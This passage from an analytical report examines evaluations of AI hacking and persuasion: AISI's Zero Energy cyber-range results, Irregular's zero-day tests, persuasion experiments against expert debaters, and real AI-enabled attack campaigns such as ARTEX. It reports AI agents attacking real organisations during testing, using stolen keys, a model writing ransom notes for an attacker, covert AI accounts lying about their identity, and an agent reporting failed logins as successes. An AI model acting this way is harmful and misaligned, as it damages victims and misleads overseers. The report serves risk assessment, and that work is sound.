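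Mathur describes the simulated company as "weakly defended", while AISI calls it hardened. Both descriptions have some basis, because the network had strong access controls, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection software, but no security staff to investigate alerts.

### "Five hours for $50"

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time in its headline and the cost, about $50, in the text. Both figures are correct, but they describe only the fastest of the 12 runs. The median run, which Engadget reports in the sentence after the $50 figure, took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

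The fastest of 12 runs will nearly always be faster than a typical one, and the fastest of 50 would probably be faster still. An attacker cannot choose in advance to have the fast run, but could come closest by starting 12 copies together and stopping them all when one succeeds. At the same rates, running 12 copies for five hours and 18 minutes would cost roughly $600 to $700, so an attacker could plausibly get a result in that time, but not for $50. A dozen copies in one network would also be easier to notice and might interfere with one another.

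"Cracks" is also misleading, because the models did not have to break in from outside. An error in the setup let them reach internal systems that AISI had intended them to reach only by hacking, although they still had no login details. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", in a passage that Mathur quotes. Real networks contain configuration errors too, so using this one was not cheating. But the five hours do not include the initial break-in, which might take an attacker much longer or fail. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

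The simulation also had no security team watching for intruders. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, plenty of time for a competent team to notice one. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off.

Other conditions made the models look worse than they might be in practice. The models had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The test therefore does not set an upper limit on what the models can do, and it also does not measure their success rate against a defended company.

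The headline suggests a comparison with human hackers, but there is no measured human time to compare with. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but does not report that anyone has done it. Help Net Security's detailed account of Zero Energy gives no human time. The test provides no evidence that a person would need days or weeks, as many readers will assume, though they may well be right.

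A more accurate headline would be that GPT-6.2 Astra, starting inside a small simulated network with no security staff, reached its goal in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours for $168. This consistency is arguably more important than the speed. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. In April, the best model had failed seven times in ten on an easier range.

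### Irregular's tests and the "Critical" rating

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware as well as simulations. Its FrontierCyber tests require a model to find zero-days, which are flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
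| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large at every difficulty level except the last. Puzzlingly, Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Either there are too few challenges for the percentages to be reliable, or Irregular's ratings don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models. In either case, "39% on Hard" doesn't translate into a level of human skill.

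On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack and recover from its mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once, which is a lenient measure.

OpenAI drew its own conclusion before releasing the model. It has a set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, which ties the abilities of its models to the safeguards they need. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

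- it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

Neither criterion depends on how well people perform. A top human team might meet both, so a "Critical" rating does not mean that a model is superhuman. A model could also win every hacking contest and still not qualify if it needed help with hardened systems. The rating measures danger, and OpenAI assigns it to its own products. The company has mixed incentives because a "Critical" rating helps advertise a model as powerful but also requires OpenAI to protect it more strictly.

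The evidence fits the second criterion better than the first. Both Astra models completed Zero Energy, which had a hardened target, a broad goal and no known route. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the behaviour AISI observed supports the rating. On zero-days, Irregular's results show a strong improvement, but the zero at the Elite level suggests that some well-protected systems were still beyond the model. The rating can still be right, because a model needs to meet only one criterion. OpenAI has since given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in a document quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

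Ordinary users do not get all of this ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that when testers tried to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. AISI disabled such protections when it ran Zero Energy. That was the right way to measure what a model can do, but it does not show how much help ordinary users could get from it.

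### Better than which hackers?

The strongest case for calling AI hacking "superhuman" is its speed. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, about 70 times as fast as the 12 hours or so that AISI thought an expert might need. This was only one task, and the human time was again an estimate, but even if a very good expert needed only a fifth of that time, the model would still have been about 14 times as fast.

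AI is also better than many people who hack competitively or for a living. A version of ARTEMIS built on 2025 models beat nine of ten professionals, and that system is now old. In the published comparisons, however, AI did not beat the best people. One professional beat ARTEMIS, a human team finished four puzzles ahead of the best AI team at NeuroGrid, and 17 teams finished ahead of the agent at Codegate. By the definition used here, none of those AI systems was superhuman at hacking as a whole.

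All three comparisons took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so older contest results are a poor guide to the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra could plausibly beat every human team at Codegate. But AISI and Irregular compared the Astra models with other models, and the earlier studies compared weaker models with people. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the newest models with the best hackers on the same task, which is the evidence needed to call the models "superhuman".

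AISI could run one by giving a few leading professional teams the same starting point in Zero Energy and the same goal. It would have to decide whether the teams could use AI. Banning it would give a clean human baseline, but the teams would not be working as the best hackers now do. If AISI allowed it, the test would show whether those hackers still add anything to what the AI can do alone, which is closer to what an employer or an intelligence agency would want to know.

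## Persuasion: experiments against ordinary and expert people

Researchers have compared recent models with highly skilled people on the same persuasion task, a comparison still missing for hacking. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report that AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. Six months earlier, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between large language models and people. Both results can be right, partly because the studies measured different things.

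### Measuring a change of mind

In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. They then had a text conversation with a persuader and answered the same questions again. A randomly chosen control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political, because people may answer slightly differently the second time even if nobody has argued with them.

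Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 58 among people who talked with a persuader, and from 45 to 46 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then

(58 − 45) − (46 − 45) = 12 percentage points.

The researchers' statistical model makes essentially this comparison, adjusting for the issue, the person's starting opinion and how many conversations they had already had.

An average effect of 12 points does not show how many people changed sides, because everybody might have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of them by 48 and the rest not at all. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted the people who switched. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

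To pool studies that use different scales, Hölbling and colleagues expressed the results in a common unit, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.02 means the averages are a fiftieth of a standard deviation apart.

Some studies measure how persuasive people find a message, which is easier than measuring whether it changed their minds. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), readers gave AI-written donation appeals an average rating of 5.09 and human-written ones 4.84, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. A charity could not tell from these ratings which appeal would bring in more money.

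### Seven studies without an overall winner

Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments, published up to May 2025, that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Only seven of 112 records met their criteria. These studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 results. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

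The results behind the average varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation was more than chance would explain. The models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the results came from single messages and five from conversations, on subjects that included vaccination, politics and quiz questions.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained the variation between studies. None was statistically significant by itself, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. In the combined analysis, AI did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation, and better on health than on politics.

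These figures are fragile because the combined analysis fits six numbers to results from seven studies, and a model with that much freedom can match almost any data. Hölbling and colleagues warned of this overfitting. The analysis also implies that, after adjusting for format and subject, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The results are good evidence that the setting matters, but not of how much each part of it matters.

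Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, had an automated system search the literature and pool the results again. It included eight studies and got a g of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. They describe this as close to the original result, and it was within their allowed margin of 0.20. But the original found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, while the automated version found AI slightly more persuasive. The lead researcher of the original also judged one of the eight studies irrelevant. With so few studies, the answer can depend on which two or three someone includes.

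### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data. In the three experiments on opinions, the conversations covered ten British policy positions and lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine. They instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by giving information.

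AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points more than the control conversation. All four groups of people moved them less:

| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
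| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international contest | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted to choose the ten positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI. The canvassers received £140 an hour and had a week's notice of the issues. Lack of motivation is therefore a poor explanation for the human results, though it might explain results in a study that pays strangers a flat fee.

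Expertise made less difference than one might expect. The debaters beat random laypeople by 3.6 points, less than AI's lead over the debaters. The tournament winners did about as well as people who persuade strangers for a living.

AI was ahead on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, to check whether any individual matched AI. The highest of the 318 estimates, for one of the debaters, was 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments.

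These estimates come from a model that pulls each person's result towards the average of their group. Some adjustment is sensible because random laypeople had only about eight conversations each, so a few easily persuaded listeners could greatly inflate someone's result. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 results were above AI's by a conventional statistical test, fewer than the roughly 16 that could be expected by chance. The experiments therefore identified nobody who reliably beat AI, though eight conversations would rarely be enough to recognise an exceptional persuader among the laypeople.

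By the definition used here, AI was superhuman at changing a stranger's stated opinion on a policy in a short text conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

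After coaching, the debaters still trailed AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points before. Their own improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

Slowing the AI did close it. The researchers limited some of the models to messages about as long as the debaters' and made them wait about as long before replying:

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
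|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI had as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so conversation length does not explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

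The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven. They also found the slower AI more human.

Across 13 groups and conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between AI and people. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were wrong.

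A larger set of experiments had already suggested that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

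In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the restricted AI's persuasion by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models, but it suggests that later claims in a conversation add less persuasion than earlier ones.

### More skilled, or only faster?

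Per message, the models were about as persuasive as the best people in the experiments. They were much more persuasive when they could write five times as much without a pause. When slowed to a debater's pace, they still did far better than random laypeople. Their effect was close to the coached debaters' 9.7 points, while the laypeople's was 4.7. Speed therefore explains more of AI's lead over the experts than of its lead over ordinary people.

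Brundage and colleagues treated exceeding human ability and being efficient as separate properties. They are hard to separate in a text conversation, because a persuader who writes faster can make more claims before the other person leaves, and more claims change more minds. A campaign that wants votes has no reason to care whether its chatbot persuades people through eloquence or through the number of claims it makes.

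The explanation matters for predicting where else AI would win. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and if AI's advantage over experts comes mostly from producing more words, it should shrink on the telephone. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and few people would listen that long without interrupting.

Some of the human disadvantage also came from the rules of the experiment. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with prepared arguments to paste could send 300 words almost as quickly as a chatbot. Prepared arguments might close part of the gap far more cheaply than coaching, but nobody has tested this on the same task.

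The restriction may also have been unfair to the AI. It changed length and delay together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The models followed the length limit only loosely, and the researchers had to reset the target every day to bring the average down. A model trained to write short, persuasive messages might do better than one merely told to be brief.

### Why the two papers can both be right

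Seven of the 12 results in the meta-analysis came from single messages, in which neither side can use speed to say more in reply. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its message.

However, adding the relevant numbers from the combined analysis by Hölbling and colleagues gives AI an advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations in political conversations with GPT-4, but practically none (−0.015) with Claude 3.5 or 3.7. These fitted values are unreliable for the reasons already given, but they do rule out the idea that AI is more persuasive than people whenever it can hold a conversation. The 2026 experiments mostly used newer models and gave them the instruction that had worked best in earlier tests.

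The results also look closer when expressed in the same unit. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used a similar 100-point scale, and its figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. On that basis, the leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points over the four human groups equal a g of roughly 0.17 to 0.30. That is clearly more than 0.02, but it is still a small difference by the usual conventions, even if the lead over every group is reliable.

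Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also showed that strong effects were not limited to the models of early 2026. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with GPT-5.6 Terra, and in the standard version agreement rose by 12.6 points. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12.9 above, because it measures the change from before to after the conversation without subtracting the change after a non-persuasive one, and because the researchers chose issues on which AI had been persuasive before. The experiment did not include human persuaders, so the evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts still comes from one research group.

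### Money and signatures

People can give a higher rating on a scale without acting on it, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues involved real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts. The 14.7 pence difference is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The claim that AI was "more than 3x" as effective is much less precise, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

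Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations. The firm's own record supports this. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and people presumably think harder about £36.50 of their own money than about a bonus they have just received. Because so little was at stake, the experiment also hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

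*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The experiments did not include human persuaders for comparison.

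Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. But their first study compared only 15 combinations of model and method, and its correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5. The evidence that different methods work for opinions and actions is better than the evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

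The claim-counting explanation may therefore not apply to the charity experiment. Claude was told to give facts about what a donation achieves, and participants rated it above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, most of all on helping them form a concrete plan to give. No version of the AI had to write at human speed, so it is unclear why it did better than the canvassers.

### How long the effects last

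In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. The follow-up on opinions drew answers from 2,782 people, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

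Some of the effect remained after ten months, which is evidence that at least some participants had changed their minds and were not merely trying to please the researchers. But about 85% of the effect had faded by then, so a campaign would have to time its conversations carefully or repeat them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Much of the loss seems to happen early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a similar figure of about a third for Americans who had talked with chatbots about presidential candidates. The original effect in that study was also smaller. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale.

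Changes in feelings may fade faster than changes in opinions about policy. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured how warmly Americans felt towards supporters of the other party after a five-minute chat with AI. Only about 21% of the effect remained a week later.

### Getting people to listen

The participants in all these experiments were paid, whereas someone who gets an unwanted message can delete it, as most recipients of phishing emails do. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could leave after two exchanges, but most stayed for several more. They were also talking with strangers, and people may respond differently to a friend or a doctor they trust.

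*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. Over eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

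Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this for chatbots that people use for other purposes. The stealth chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so its weak effect may reflect a lack of opportunities more than of skill. A campaign that starts the conversation itself has to get people to reply instead.

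American campaigns tried this in 2026 with AI that answers voters' text messages. According to a partner at one firm, quoted in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), about 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Long conversations therefore reach 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted. If each had the full 12.9-point effect, the average shift across everyone contacted would be 0.06 to 0.26 points. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that by the autumn the same firm had sent over three million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts.

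The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI saves. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that, with this cost included, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but far less than one would expect from comparing the cost of generating a chatbot's text with a canvasser's wages.

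In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for an effect of AI persuasion on the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because nearly all that money went on pictures and videos. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that many of these showed scenes too absurd to believe. The low response to campaign texts is a better reason to doubt that chatbots changed many votes.

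Linch gives this lack of visible influence more weight than the experiments, and puts AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping mass opinion. A 14-minute chat doesn't test those abilities, so the judgement doesn't contradict the experimental results.

AI may do even better outside the laboratory if people are already willing to listen. Linch describes two tests of GPT-4o based on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, which placed at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers from Zurich secretly used the model on the forum itself, where its accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts also lied about who they were (one posed as a rape victim), which no ethics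 board would normally allow in an experiment.

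## From a test result to harm in the world

A model that passes a hacking test has harmed nobody. Before the same ability can do damage, somebody has to:

1. get access to a capable model despite its safeguards;
2. reach a real target;
3. avoid the target's defenders, or finish before they react;
4. turn access to the target into money, information or disruption.

Both of OpenAI's Astra models passed AISI's Zero Energy test, but the test covered only part of the second step. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI says an attacker would still have to get past safeguards, make the initial break-in and contend with defenders.

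An attacker has to get hold of a model only once, but must repeat the other three steps for every target. If r is the chance of getting into a target, d the chance of then escaping the defenders, and g the chance of gaining something after that, attacks on N targets succeed N × r × d × g times on average. With invented values of 5%, 50% and 20%, an attack on one target has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, so an attacker who tries 2,000 targets can expect about ten successes.

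Persuasion and targeting also involve steps between a test result and harm. A chatbot that changes minds in a paid experiment still has to get voters to answer its messages. A military that uses AI to identify targets already has the system and the weapons, so the danger lies more in acting on wrong or outdated information. Hacking has the most evidence from outside the laboratory.

### Getting a model that will help

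AISI's test leaves out the safeguards that developers of closed models can use, such as training models to refuse requests, watching for misuse and banning users. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as possibly high-risk, and checks that jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals) from earlier rounds of testing no longer work.

Safeguards on one model matter less if attackers can use another. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing that connects hacking tools to a language model of the user's choice. A developer called Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes an FBI notice of 13 November about these attacks. ARTEX works with Claude and GPT, but the attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash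 models, which were cheap and capable enough, and apparently complied with their requests. The attackers seem to have cared more about price and compliance than about having the most capable model.

Attackers can also steal access to commercial AI services. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for other people's keys to these services and using stolen keys to pay for more searching, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

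Open-weight models almost remove this first step. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI tested two such models and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle.

### Reaching the target

In Zero Energy the models started inside a network with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. AISI acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Help Net Security, that a company without cloud services is unusual today. Some of these omissions made the test easier than reality, because a cloud provider's security might stop an intruder, and others made it harder, because a forgotten server might let one in.

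According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and staff apps. Attackers also seldom need a new flaw. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* cites figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received official identifiers in 2025. That year, an American government catalogue recorded about 400 newly exploited ones, and around 40 that were zero-days when attackers first used them. The true numbers are presumably higher, because the catalogue lists only exploitation that somebody noticed. Even so, tests that reward finding zero-days measure a skill that most attackers have not needed.

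AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents AISI was testing in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations on the internet, without success. In separate incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did get into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Hiding from defenders or outrunning them

Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody to investigate alerts. Irregular did test the skill of avoiding detection, in a set of small challenges, and the newer model was apparently no better at it. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same set, Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%.

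A fast enough attacker may not need to hide. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that can set off alarms, but the FBI found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until nine, an attacker that fast would already have had privileged access for hours. The victims of those intrusions were probably easier targets than Zero Energy.

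### Turning access into gain

The Zero Energy test ended when a model recovered an administrator's credential, which by itself earns an attacker nothing. The attacker still has to find something worth stealing and turn it into money, often through money mules, who Herley said are scarce.

AI can do some of this work too. Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which one attacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. Claude looked for vulnerable companies, sorted the stolen data, calculated ransoms based on the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000, but the victims may have paid less or nothing.

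An attack can also do harm without benefiting the attacker. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that payments continued and that the department had found no evidence that it had lost customers' data. In Canada, the government warned that it might take public websites offline while it installed security patches. Precautions like these are part of the harm an attack does, but a count of stolen records would not include them.

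### How the National Cyber Security Centre read the results

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh called the Zero Energy results a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into the networks of some British organisations on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

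Haigh also wrote, in passages quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that the results did not prove AI could reliably compromise "any hardened organization today" and were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These statements are compatible because, as Haigh pointed out, many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. His view that some are already vulnerable is a judgement based on the NCSC's experience, since nobody has run the Astra models against a sample of British companies. He did not say how large the vulnerable share might be, but even 2% would be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of companies.

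Haigh expected open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to be available during 2027, citing AISI's work for a lag of four to six months behind closed models. AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the longer cyber ranges it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

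OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. An equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, would arrive between March and June. The longer lags may be a better guide to a whole attack, although AISI has few ranges and so treats them as weaker evidence.

The projection also assumes that open-weight developers can match the advances of 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier ones. AISI warned that its measurement did not predict this even for the spring models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But AISI had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

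### Attacks attributed to AI

In November 2026 several governments blamed AI for attacks on their systems. The European Commission confirmed what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign", according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity service reportedly found that the attackers had used ARTEX. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November. Five days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack on the pensions department.

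The ARTEX campaigns are better documented, partly because several security companies investigated them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* collects the numbers:

| Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, aligned with China | Over 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments of ConnectWise customers | At least 162 compromised |
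| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| Seven suspects arrested in South Korea | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |

Attackers are known to have broken into roughly 7% of the targets in the first campaign and 4% in the second. These shares are rough because some victims may not have noticed or reported a break-in. News reports can easily blur the distinction between targets and victims. Infosecurity Magazine describes the ConnectWise attack as having "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers, whereas IBTimes UK makes clear that these were attempts. Counting every attempt as a break-in would overstate the number of known break-ins about fourteenfold.

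ARTEX is an example of modest skill applied at scale. Its users mostly ran cheap models, and most of the attempts in those two campaigns apparently failed. The FBI concluded that it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The NCSC found much the same in the wider rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The weaknesses were not new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is close to the expansion of existing threats that Brundage and colleagues predicted. Microsoft has also linked ARTEX to established groups such as Salt Typhoon, so not all its users are beginners.

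Reports of attacks are a biased sample. Noisy attacks are easier to notice than quiet ones, so skilled intruders may be missing from the reports. A company such as Anthropic can see misuse of its own models, but no developer can see what somebody does with an open-weight model on a private computer. The attackers' own records may also be unreliable. Amazon observed agents but could not verify their reports of what they had achieved elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues had seen their own agent report failed logins as successes.

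People can also attribute an attack to AI too soon. The British government has not identified the tools used against the pensions department, and its statement is not a forensic finding. Burnham cited the attack while arguing for international safeguards. A hacked organisation may also find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that it had left a server unpatched.

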